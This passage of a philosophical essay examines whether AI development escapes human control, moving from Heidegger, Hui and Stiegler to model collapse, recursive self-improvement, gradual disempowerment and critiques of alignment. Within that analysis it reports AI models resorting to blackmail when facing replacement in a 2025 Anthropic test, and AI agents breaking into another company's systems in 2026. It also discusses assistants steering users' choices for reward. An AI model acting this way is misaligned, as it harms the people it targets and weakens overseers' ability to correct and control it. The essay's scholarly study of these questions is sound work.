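This is a good reason to distrust the grammar, but it does not refute Ellul. "The market raised the price of wheat" names no person either, yet an economist can say who bought and who sold. A defender of the competitive version of Ellul's thesis can likewise name the firms, the states and the penalties for holding back.

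### Heidegger on cybernetics and Hui on recursion

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures the result. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of control through this kind of feedback. In "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking" (1964), Heidegger predicted that cybernetics would soon steer all the sciences. In a 1967 lecture in Athens, he described a world in which the feedback loop serves as the model for machines, living things and society. In that world, the difference between an automatic machine and an animal disappears because both process information, and human freedom appears only as a disturbance in the calculation.

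Heidegger was describing how scientists had come to see the world, not predicting machines that build better machines, so his claim extends his account of enframing. As a forecast it was half right, because cybernetics soon broke up as a discipline but biologists, economists and engineers kept its vocabulary of feedback and information.

Hui developed the idea in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019). A recursive process uses the result of each step to determine the next and can make use of accidents along the way, whereas a clock repeats one movement until it runs down. A video platform, for example, shows a viewer a clip, records how long she watches and adjusts what it shows next. Her habits change in response, which changes the data the platform collects from her. Hui thinks that machines of this kind are more like organisms we live in than tools we hold. He traces the idea to Kant, who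 held that the parts of a living thing produce and maintain one another.

A recursive system need not be closed. Vaccari cites Hui's view that a technological system this vast and fragile remains open to accident and variety. Anyone who claims that the system produces itself would have to show that its own outputs are enough to keep it going. Evidence that it needs constant correction or supplies from outside would count against the claim.

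### Carrière on thought that needs no data

In the introduction to Ulysse Carrière's short book *Technically Man Dwells upon this Earth* (2023), Louis Morelle describes thinking as "a self-differential engine" that makes its own path by endlessly dividing itself. The phrase refers to thought, not to a self-producing technical system, and Carrière uses a similar view of thought to distinguish it from machines.

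Carrière rejects exteriorisation as a general account of technics. Someone who picks up a stone and sharpens it has only modified an existing thing. In the Levallois method, prehistoric toolmakers first prepared a block of stone so that they could strike off a flake of a planned shape. For Carrière this technique is productive, because it brings into existence something new and, with it, a space in which people dwell. AI is also productive in this sense, but it needs data to work from, whereas the intellect, in Carrière's view, needs no input. A perfect AI with all the data available in Venice in 1570 could have painted masterpieces in the established style, but it could not have broken with that style as Titian did in his late work. On this view, machines can and should take over whatever merely extends existing conditions, including most art and journalism, which would free artists for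 the rest.

Carrière argues against accelerationists, who welcome the fusion of capital and AI as the arrival of a kind of god. Following Marx, Carrière replies that machinery seems an alien power because it is capital, not because it is machinery. For example, a teenager who builds a small motor for a science fair does not find it threatening. A reader could infer that AI safety researchers make a similar mistake and attribute to machines a threat that comes from capital, but Carrière's argument is not about safety research. The inference also would not help an engineer determine whether a trained system will obey its operators, whoever owns it.

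The contrast between thought and data is too sharp. Titian had input too, since he trained in Giovanni Bellini's workshop. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, without copying human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Carrière could answer that the program was given the rules. That is true, and the rules also made its games useful for training, because they determined which side had won.

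### Training models on the output of models

Suppose a developer trains a language model, then trains each new model only on the previous model's output. A bell curve gives a simple example of what goes wrong. We draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. We then fit a new curve to those numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable, and draw the next 100 numbers from the new curve.

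The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. The numbers are closer to that mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is too small, on average 99/100 of the true variance. After *t* generations, the expected variance is the original multiplied by 0.99 to the power *t*, which leaves about 37% when *t* is 100. A few runs with a wide spread pull up this average, and in the median run only about 13% of the variance remains. Rare values disappear first, since a sample of 100 will probably miss an event with a chance of one in a thousand, and the next curve then makes it rarer still. In language, the rare values would include unusual words, minority dialects and odd opinions.

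In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text its predecessor had generated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

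Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained why this helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new data set replaces the last. If developers instead add new data to everything they already have, the second generation contributes a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Similarly, the bell curve's expected variance levels off at about 99% of its original value if half of every hundred numbers come from the original distribution.

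Developers now use model output deliberately, but they mix and filter it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model partly on some 600,000 worked solutions that an earlier version had written, and that it had kept only solutions that passed a check. For mathematics and code the check can be a known answer or a test program, which works much as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. (The companies with the largest models publish little about the proportions they use.)

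So a loop that runs only on its own outputs decays, and the loops that improve rely on something outside them. This is evidence against a literally self-sufficient system, but hardly against Hui, who allows for accident. The worry that models will make writing more uniform remains. No program can test whether a condolence letter is good, and if the judge is another model that gives higher scores to familiar phrases, filtering by those scores may itself make writing less varied.

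### AI systems that do AI research

When AI systems do AI research, they produce better AI systems, which comes closer to self-production. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though this doesn't measure Claude's share of discoveries. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.

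Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration, which people often conflate as recursive self-improvement. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs return to it as inputs, which is arguably true of most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI capabilities would grow ever faster even with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power for training.

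Whether this happens depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three of them:

- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- the response of capabilities to better algorithms;
- the response of research effort to greater capabilities.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one proportionally faster. If it is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

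Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capabilities to better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capabilities on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The remaining elasticity must be more than about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5) for the product of the three to exceed 1. This means that one more point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from companies' reports of their engineers' gains that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6, well below 1.

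They call this a rough calculation and say that the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Even then, the acceleration might not last. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest becomes the bottleneck. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without being as useful in the wider economy, where results are harder to check.

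On these estimates, AI research in September 2026 is recursive in Hui's sense but does not yet produce its own acceleration, which still depends on people, chips and investors' money. The phrase "a system that produces itself" may turn out to be accurate, depending on a number that companies could measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the data needed to estimate that number, such as how much they spend on running AI systems for research.

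### Gradual disempowerment

AI safety has its own account of a system that escapes control without any machine rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want, but argue that these institutions don't do so by nature. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly, perhaps mainly, because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so most of the economy consists of people working for other people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order.

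If AI does this work more cheaply, both supports weaken. People without wages have less to spend, and a strike by workers nobody needs has no effect. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which can neglect the public because its money comes from sources such as oil. Where institutions already reward harmful conduct, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

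Kulveit and colleagues next argue that one institution would not rescue another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and opinion. Remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs them. In the end people could no longer command resources or influence events, and might not even be able to get food. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as an existential catastrophe and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

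In this story every AI system may do exactly what its user asks, and the pressure comes from competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a cautious state falls behind its rivals. AI output can also shape later models through culture. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers reported them, so the character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from another company.

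Ellul also described a process that nobody intends, in which each step looks sensible and the parts reinforce one another. But he thought that technique had already escaped control by 1954, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines left people indispensable and that AI may be the first technology that does not. Their account is easier to test, because they predict that human influence will decline as institutions need people less, and they propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. It also largely avoids Vaccari's objection, because they say which firms and governments would act and why.

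Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions by whether they satisfy human preferences. But as in preference training, the machines may have shaped those preferences, so people's contentment would be weak evidence that institutions serve them well. In a footnote, they concede that culture shapes what people want, but say we can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. That comparison requires an account of welfare that goes beyond preferences, which they do not supply.

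One published reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual accounts assume technological progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. This is open to question, because mass unemployment or a tax revolt could disrupt the investment and supply chains on which further progress depends. The early stages of disempowerment might therefore stop the later ones. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI would also help governments contain unrest.

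The comparison with oil states is also open to question. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to undermine democracy. Pensioners have considerable political power in many countries, although most no longer work. Institutions can evidently keep serving people they do not need, at least for a time. But oil states still rely on human police and officials, and pensioners live among relatives and voters who work, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anybody's work were needed.

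### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, some leading AI companies paused part of their work, which they should not have been able to do if AI development were autonomous in Ellul's strong sense. After its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October.

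People made these decisions and gave safety as the reason, which refutes the claim that nobody can interrupt the process. The decisions are weaker evidence against the competitive version, which predicts that pauses will be short, partial or conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after the August run resumed. In February Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and according to the news site Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, the one measure that did not require its rivals to slow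 down too.

Ellul's followers could also say that a company which pauses to build better safeguards has merely answered one technique with another. Biologists paused in a similar way in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them under safety rules within about two years. On Ellul's view, the objection had become part of technique. But the scientists set the conditions and waited until they had met them, which is what control over a technology usually looks like. Their task was easier than that of the AI companies, because genetic engineering was not yet an industry and few of them stood to lose a market by waiting.

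## Whether AI hides human identity or reinforces it

When an AI company holds back a model to protect people, it relies on some idea of what people are. Critics of technology make two different complaints about such ideas. One, the concealment thesis, is that technology hides from people what they are. The other, the reinforcement thesis, is that AI and the rules meant to make it safe reinforce one idea of what people are until people live by it.

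Suppose a call centre uses a program that scores its staff for warmth, mostly by counting phrases such as "I understand how you feel". If the staff stop noticing when a caller needs something else, the program has hidden from them part of what listening involves. If the company hires and promotes people by the score, it has also made one idea of warmth the standard.

### Heidegger on meeting only ourselves

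The concealment thesis goes back to a passage in Heidegger's "The Question Concerning Technology". Under enframing, things appear as standing-reserve, stock kept ready for use, and Heidegger thinks people end up as stock too. His example is a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather did but works to supply cellulose to the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger also cites the expression "human resources".

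Heidegger says people think of themselves as lords of the earth because they have made or arranged nearly everything around them. It then seems that "man everywhere and always encounters only himself". Heidegger credits this observation to the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who spoke in the same lecture series in Munich in 1953, but calls the appearance a delusion. He says people today do not encounter themselves anywhere, by which he means their essence.

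Heidegger thinks the "essence" of human beings is that things show themselves to them in one way or another, rather than a list of human traits. He also thinks people do not choose which way things appear. The Rhine once appeared as the river of Hölderlin's hymn and now appears as a supplier of water power, though nobody decided on the change. Someone who sees only human products everywhere overlooks this, because people did not produce that way of seeing.

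The passage establishes little about chatbots, though a later reader can easily apply it to them because they learn from human writing and answer in the first person. No observation could confirm or refute Heidegger's claim about essence, and if nobody today encounters that essence, one may ask how he knows about it. He would answer that people can still notice that enframing is one way of seeing among others, but they can do so without accepting his account of what human beings essentially are.

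### Azaïs on the myth of the thinking machine

In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics* (English version, April 2025), Azaïs argues that AI in particular hides human identity, drawing on Ellul more than on Heidegger. He argues that AI researchers break reasoning, conversation and decision into tasks a computer can perform, and that the computer's version then becomes a model for people. He also argues that when an institution acts on a statistical representation of the people it deals with, it makes them more like that representation. He says trading algorithms, for example, produce the future of the market more than they predict it. In his view, AI leads people to behave like machines more than it replaces them.

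Azaïs thinks that a myth hides this change. A satellite navigation system, a melanoma detector and ChatGPT have little in common, but the story of a machine that will one day think for itself unites them as "AI". In the frightening version of the story, the machine turns on its makers, but that version also places the loss of control in the future. Ellul had argued that the technological system was already out of control. He also remarked that science fiction reassures people, because real technology looks nothing like the monsters they see in films.

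Azaïs sees alignment as part of the same confusion. Engineers try to make systems ever more autonomous and then surround them with rules, which he thinks mainly help to fit AI into ordinary use.

His account of how people adjust to software is plausible. Job applicants, for example, rewrite their CVs to suit screening programs. But he lists uses of AI without studying any of them closely, and he gives no reason to think that people who work with AI behave more mechanically than typists did in 1950. His claim about the myth is harder to assess, because he says that arguments against the myth also reinforce it and that it hardly matters whether the fear is sincere. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the claim, that stories of catastrophe draw attention away from the present, in survey experiments published in 2025. They found that reading about existential risk did not make people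 less concerned about AI's immediate harms.

### Bratton and Hui on the human as the measure

In his London talk *After Alignment*, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton (2023) argues, contrary to Heidegger, that technology shows people what they are by making the world strange to them. The telescope did this when it helped to show that the earth is not the centre of the universe. The idea of climate change depends on sensors and supercomputers, since nobody can see a global average temperature. Bratton expects similar shocks from AI.

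Bratton objects to the demand that AI should resemble us. He calls this "Reflectionism" and finds it both in chatbots that imitate people and in the view that AI is nothing more than a mirror of society. He thinks it hides deeper similarities between people and AI. For example, according to Bratton, research on how image-recognition systems find edges led scientists to a mechanism in the human brain that does much the same. If engineers tie AI closely to people's present values and self-image, they may preserve a mistaken self-image. He therefore accepts alignment as a way of making systems work but not as a long-term guide, and proposes that culture should also align itself with what AI reveals.

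Two papers support parts of this argument on different grounds. *The problem of alignment* (2025) compares alignment to the social regulation of language, which treats writing like James Joyce's as an anomaly to correct. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) warns that systems aligned with what humans perceive, or perceive as useful, will miss crucial parts of the universe, like a fisherman who uses a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that the sea contains no smaller fish.

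Bratton does not explain how to tell a discovery from an error. Other astronomers could check what Galileo had seen by pointing their own telescopes at Jupiter. Even when a discovery is correct, people still have to decide what to do about it. If a bank learns from a model that childhood illness predicts unpaid debts, it still has to decide whether to lend to people who were ill as children. People need values to decide which revelations to live by, so two-way alignment does not get beyond the question of values as it was supposed to.

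Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, attributes people's fear of AI to a mistaken belief that they are still at the centre of production. Following Simondon, he argues that artisans held that position because their tools could do little without their bodies and intelligence. Information machines organise much of the work themselves, so people who still believe they are at the centre meet constant frustration and what Hui calls "a panicked search for identity". They imagine the machine as a rival human, and the technology industry encourages this by announcing the end of one job after another. Hui would rather suspend this stereotype than the development of AI, and he recommends treating machines as prostheses that extend what people can do.

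Hui's history understates how much people resisted new machines. He says that people welcomed the relief when animals, and later steam engines, took over heavy work. But in 1830 English farm labourers smashed threshing machines, many of them driven by horses, because threshing had been their winter work and they were worried about wages. Hui also observes that few people now fear cars will slip out of our control, which is true, but people who did fear cars campaigned for driving tests, speed limits and seat belts.

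### The argument from a fixed target

Neither Bratton nor Hui sets out a step-by-step argument against alignment, but a critic can build one by adding the constitutive view, on which tools help to make people what they are:

1. To align a system, its makers need a target, such as a set of preferences or values.
2. Any such target fixes a picture of what human beings are or want.
3. Human beings change through their use of tools, including the aligned system.
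4. So alignment protects the picture and not the people.

A system with a modest target needs hardly any picture of the human. To book a user the 9.15 to Leeds, it has to understand that she wants to travel and not just to own a ticket, but it needs no theory of human nature. Nor does it need one to follow a rule that it must stop when its operator tells it to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a simple score for preferences can work well for tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh cost against quality. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that makers train on broad values, or that advise people over long periods. Makers can't always avoid the argument by choosing modest targets, since *Position* (2026) argues that work on reliability at tasks, good social judgement or preventing an AI takeover often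 undermines one of the other goals.

Much research on broader values gives little account of what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart, Shazeda Ahmed, Abeba Birhane and three others, reviews 94 papers on value alignment. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences in their place. Maximising utility, a single number for how good an outcome is, was central to 87% of them, and 91% did not specify which group of people's values they meant.

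They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static. This figure would support the critic most directly, but it is weak evidence because their annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, and their scoring rule counted values as static even when a paper just didn't explain how they change. The sample also leans towards work on preferences, because the search started from four influential papers on training models with human feedback and collected later work that cited them. In one of those four, OpenAI says its method aligned the model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not with human values in general.

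### Targets that can change

Alignment researchers have long tried to avoid locking in what people currently want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...". In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B. Yudkowsky hoped to extend this reasoning from mistaken beliefs to mistaken values, but people who thought for longer might reach different conclusions depending on where they began. He restricted the AI to acting on wishes that people would converge on, and nobody knows how many such wishes there are.

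Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had shown in 2017 why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action and lets the owner stop it, and she knows what the action is worth to her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide, though it would gain nothing by doing so if it were certain that the action would benefit her.

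The calculation assumes that the owner already has a fixed preference and that the robot merely lacks information about it. The critic objects that the exchange itself may change what the owner wants, in which case allowing for uncertainty among several fixed preferences doesn't help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues address this more directly. They point out that people's preferences change through learning and reflection, but also through drift, deliberate effort and adaptation to bad circumstances. A system can allow for learning by estimating what someone would want with better information. That doesn't help when a person takes up an art or a religion and comes to value different things, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an assistant with a standard for good assistants that the people affected would negotiate.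 A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know about a person's values, leave her free to change them and avoid manipulating her. They concede that nobody has a clear way to separate legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones.

This answers much of the second premise, since a standard for assistants describes a role and need not say what human beings are. It also makes alignment a matter of ongoing maintenance. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the hope of a final solution to a paper that promises permanent marital bliss. But someone still has to write the standard. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, discusses Pope Leo XIV's objection that values chosen in private are insufficient however well a company carries them out. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals,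 Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Revisable targets do not remove this concern, because a company could revise its target every month without consulting anyone.

The third premise, that tools change people, is plausible, but people who change still have interests. Children change faster than adults, and parents can feed them, keep them away from the road and teach them to read without deciding who they will become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote of a child's right to an open future. Adults have a similar interest in staying alive and being able to change their minds, however their tools change them.

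Even if a target contains a poor picture of people, the conclusion does not follow. For decades engineers tested cars mainly with dummies modelled on an average man. A 2011 study of American crashes found that women wearing seat belts had 47% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in comparable crashes. The inaccurate picture hurt people, but seat belts still saved women's lives. AI differs in one respect that favours the critic, because people who use it may come to resemble its picture of them, which does not happen to drivers with crash-test dummies.

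### People who adapt to machines

*The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Society*, calls this adaptation the reverse alignment problem. Designers can make machines fit human values, which are many and hard to state, or people can simplify their values until machines can satisfy them. The article argues that the simplification is already under way. (The phrase also has an approving sense, which Envisioning's *Reverse Alignment* (2026) traces to an essay by Glen Weyl and two co-authors. They use it for redesigning institutions so that societies can absorb AI.)

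The article explains the process through value capture, a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A person or institution begins with a rich value, adopts a simple measure of it, and ends up pursuing the measure instead. American law schools are a well-documented case. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them, applicants had to work out what kind of school they wanted. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that, once the rankings existed, many applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them, and schools changed their spending and admissions to raise their position. This happened without AI, but AI can apply such measures to many more activities.

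AI safety researchers have described a similar mechanism. Russell warned in 2019 that a program rewarded for clicks can do better by changing its users, so that they become more predictable, than by learning what they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how the same incentive could arise in an assistant. Suppose its reward at each moment depends on the state of the world and the task the user has set. If the assistant maximises the sum of these rewards over time, it has an incentive to influence which tasks the user sets. An assistant that receives a reward of 9 for proofreading and 4 for advice about a family quarrel gains 5 each time it persuades the user to ask for proofreading instead of advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems with no preference between sequences of tasks, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

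Smart and colleagues add that some developers now replace human raters with language models, or simulate the humans. If people adapt to a model while a second model judges whether the first is aligned, fewer of their objections will reach the developers.

People can adapt to machines without loss. They learned to put postcodes on envelopes so that machines could sort the post, and their letters meant no less to them. The reverse alignment problem arises only when adapting changes what people want, as a ranking may, rather than just how they express it, as a postcode does.

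### Whether fears about AI are projections

Hui and Azaïs both trace the fear of AI to something in the people who feel it, and others do the same. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds religious roots in the conviction that intelligence must leave humankind behind as it perfects itself, and connects this conviction with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

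Such explanations may be correct, but the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is warranted. A man may fear dogs because one bit him when he was four, and the dog at the gate may still be dangerous. The explanation does weaken his fear as evidence, because if he would fear any dog, his fear is no evidence that this one is dangerous. Similarly, if safety researchers would be alarmed whatever the systems did, their alarm alone should persuade nobody. Critics would still need to answer the researchers' arguments and their records of what systems have done.

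Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, makes a better version of the argument by claiming that projection affects the evidence itself. She examines a 2025 test by Anthropic in which models acting as an office assistant called Alex resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. She argues that engineers had already called the set-up an "agent" before they found agency in the results. Drawing on Nietzsche, she attributes this to grammar, which gives every deed a doer. She thinks the main risk comes from incoherent systems combined with people who misread them, particularly in companies and armies.

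This is a good reason to describe such tests more carefully. A tester can compare how often a model sends a threatening email when the scenario includes its replacement and when it does not, without saying that the model wants anything. But if threats are more frequent in one condition, they are a problem for the company that deploys the model and for an executive who receives one, even if the model wants nothing and the email has no author.

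### Wolfendale against both camps

In his Aeon essay "Geist in the machine", Peter Wolfendale rejects the picture of the human on each side of this quarrel. He begins with the old dispute between people who explain away whatever is special about human beings and people who call it a mystery or a divine spark. According to Patrick Tanguay's summary on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Wolfendale thinks the AI debate repeats an eighteenth-century conflict between mechanism and romanticism. Rationalists such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume that intelligence comes down to calculation, while romantics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Alva Noë hold that something in human thought, such as meaning or embodiment, can never be mechanised. Wolfendale finds both positions insufficient.

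Someone who rejects both can hold that human thought can be explained, and perhaps reproduced, even though it does not consist of maximising a score. This would conflict with the view of Azaïs, who treats any attempt to model intelligence in a computer as a reduction of it. It would also count against alignment research that treats every hard choice as a calculation. It is less clearly a criticism of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which allows people's aims to change as they reflect, although he hoped a machine could work out what those aims would become.

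### Whether both theses can be true

The two theses are compatible, and reinforcement can cause concealment. Staff in the call centre who have learned to use the phrases that score well may stop noticing the forms of warmth that the program does not count. Bratton in effect combines reinforcement with the opposite of concealment, since he thinks AI reveals what people are, while the demand that it be humanlike hinders this.

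Heidegger's version is harder to combine with the constitutive view. He thinks enframing hides people's essence, but if Stiegler is right that there was no complete human before the tool, there may be no such essence. A picture of people could even become accurate if they lived by it for long enough. If every call handler eventually thought of warmth as a list of phrases, the program's picture of them would be correct. A critic could no longer complain that it hid what they were, and would have to say instead that they had become worse at something that matters.

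Callers can help to settle whether the program leaves something out. If the warmth scores rise for a year while callers report that their problems go unsolved as often as before, the company has learned that it does. The company doesn't need a theory of the human essence to find this out, as long as it asks the callers and doesn't have the same program score their answers.

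## Whether preference training domesticates human desire

Laboratories train models to give the answers people choose. People use those models every day, and they may come to want what the models are good at giving. A critic can therefore argue that AI safety, by taming the machine, also tames its users. The argument needs an account of desire, which Stiegler supplies, and an account of taming, for which critics can turn to the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. It also needs evidence that using a trained model changes what people want, not only what they read or write.

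### Desire and drive

Stiegler took the terms "drive" and "desire" from Freud. A drive seeks satisfaction and uses up whatever provides it, while desire puts the same energy into an object over time and can wait. Krzykawski (2022), in *Technika i pragnienie w dobie automatyzacji. Od Marcusego do Stieglera*, writes that a drive consumes its object at once, whereas desire raises its object above the ordinary and looks after it. A boy who watches clips of guitarists until he falls asleep is following a drive. If he practises scales for two years because of a piece he cannot yet play, he is acting on desire.

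Desire is made out of drives, so drives are not bad in themselves. In *Pharmacology of Desire*, a 2010 lecture, Stiegler describes how people bind their drives to objects with the help of figures they admire and practices they inherit from older generations. Freud used the word "sublimation" for redirecting this energy towards pursuits such as art and science. Krzykawski notes that Stiegler uses the word in a more egalitarian way, so that its object could be a garden or a football club just as it could be a symphony.

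The object of desire also has to seem singular. In *From Libidinal Economy to the Ecology of the Spirit* (2012), an interview with Frédéric Neyrat, Stiegler says that people can only desire what appears infinite to them, even if they know that desire is finite. His examples are his wife, his children and certain works he admires. Nobody can calculate the value of these, because calculation requires a common measure.

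Yet desire depends on artefacts. Stiegler borrows the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea of the transitional object, such as a small child's teddy bear. A factory may have made thousands of identical bears, but the child will not accept another. Stiegler does not think mass production rules out singularity, and he tells Neyrat that calculation and the incalculable are not opposites. Factories make musical instruments, for example, without making everyone's music the same.

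Stiegler differs here from Herbert Marcuse, who argued in *Eros and Civilization* (1955) that industrial capitalism represses people more than civilisation requires, and who wanted to free their instincts. Stiegler replies that there is no natural desire to free, because desire has always taken shape with artefacts. He worries that desire breaks down into drives in consumer society. A critic who wants laboratories to remove a model's safety training so that users can follow any impulse is therefore closer to Marcuse than to Stiegler.

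### How companies calculate what people will want

Factories that can make more than people need depend on consumers who keep wanting new things. Stiegler traces the techniques for producing such wants to Edward Bernays, who used the ideas of his uncle, Freud, to build up public relations in America. Stiegler calls the result psychopower, the control of consumers' behaviour by directing their desire towards goods.

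In Stiegler's view, psychopower destroys the desire it exploits. To sell a new telephone, a company has to detach people from the one they have, so consumers learn not to become attached to anything. Stiegler calls this an economy of infidelity. Desire needs attachment, and without it people fall back on drives. They get less enjoyment from consumption and consume more to make up for it, which deepens the loss. Eventually this harms capitalism too, because it depends on people being motivated to work and buy.

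*Suffocated Desire, or How the Cultural Industry Destroys the Individual* (Stiegler, 2011), first published in 2004, is mainly about television. Stiegler argues that millions of people who watch the same programme at the same hour accumulate the same memories and end up with little to say to one another. Patrick Le Lay, the head of the French channel TF1, had described his product as "available brain time" for sale to Coca-Cola. But the essay also mentions services that recommend books bought by readers of the same book, and search engines that promote the most consulted pages, which leads more people to consult them.

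Stiegler later gave these predictions a larger role. According to Creative Disturbance's summary of his discussion with the art critic Colette Tron, he held that technology companies' algorithms profile users, anticipate their needs and steer their behaviour. He argues in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* that such automatic decisions bypass deliberation and connect with people's drives. Krzykawski concludes that desire fades when a system anticipates it, because automation can only strengthen what already exists, whereas desire reaches for a world that does not exist yet.

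That conclusion is hasty, because a librarian who knows what a reader has borrowed also predicts what she will like, and may hand her a book that changes her life. The claim about popularity has better support. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which some 14,000 visitors to a website could download songs by unknown bands. When visitors saw how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular, and different songs became popular in separate groups of visitors. Seeing the download counts changed what people chose, but the experiment did not test whether they had lost the ability to love a song.

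Stiegler relies largely on testimony for his claim that desire itself is disappearing. He tells Neyrat that psychiatrists at a 2005 conference in La Rochelle said they were diagnosing the same thing in their patients. He also treats identical programmes and individual recommendations alike as threats to singularity, so it is hard to say what would count against his view. His example of musical instruments suggests a better test, which is whether a system leaves people taking part in an activity or only receiving its products.

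### Sloterdijk on taming people

Sloterdijk presented "Rules for the Human Park" at Elmau castle in Bavaria in July 1999, as a reply to Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism". He described humanism as an attempt to tame people by getting them to read. He said that books are long letters to friends, and that in ancient Rome they competed with the amphitheatre, where crowds learned to enjoy killing. He thought radio, television and computer networks had ended the period when literature could hold a society together.

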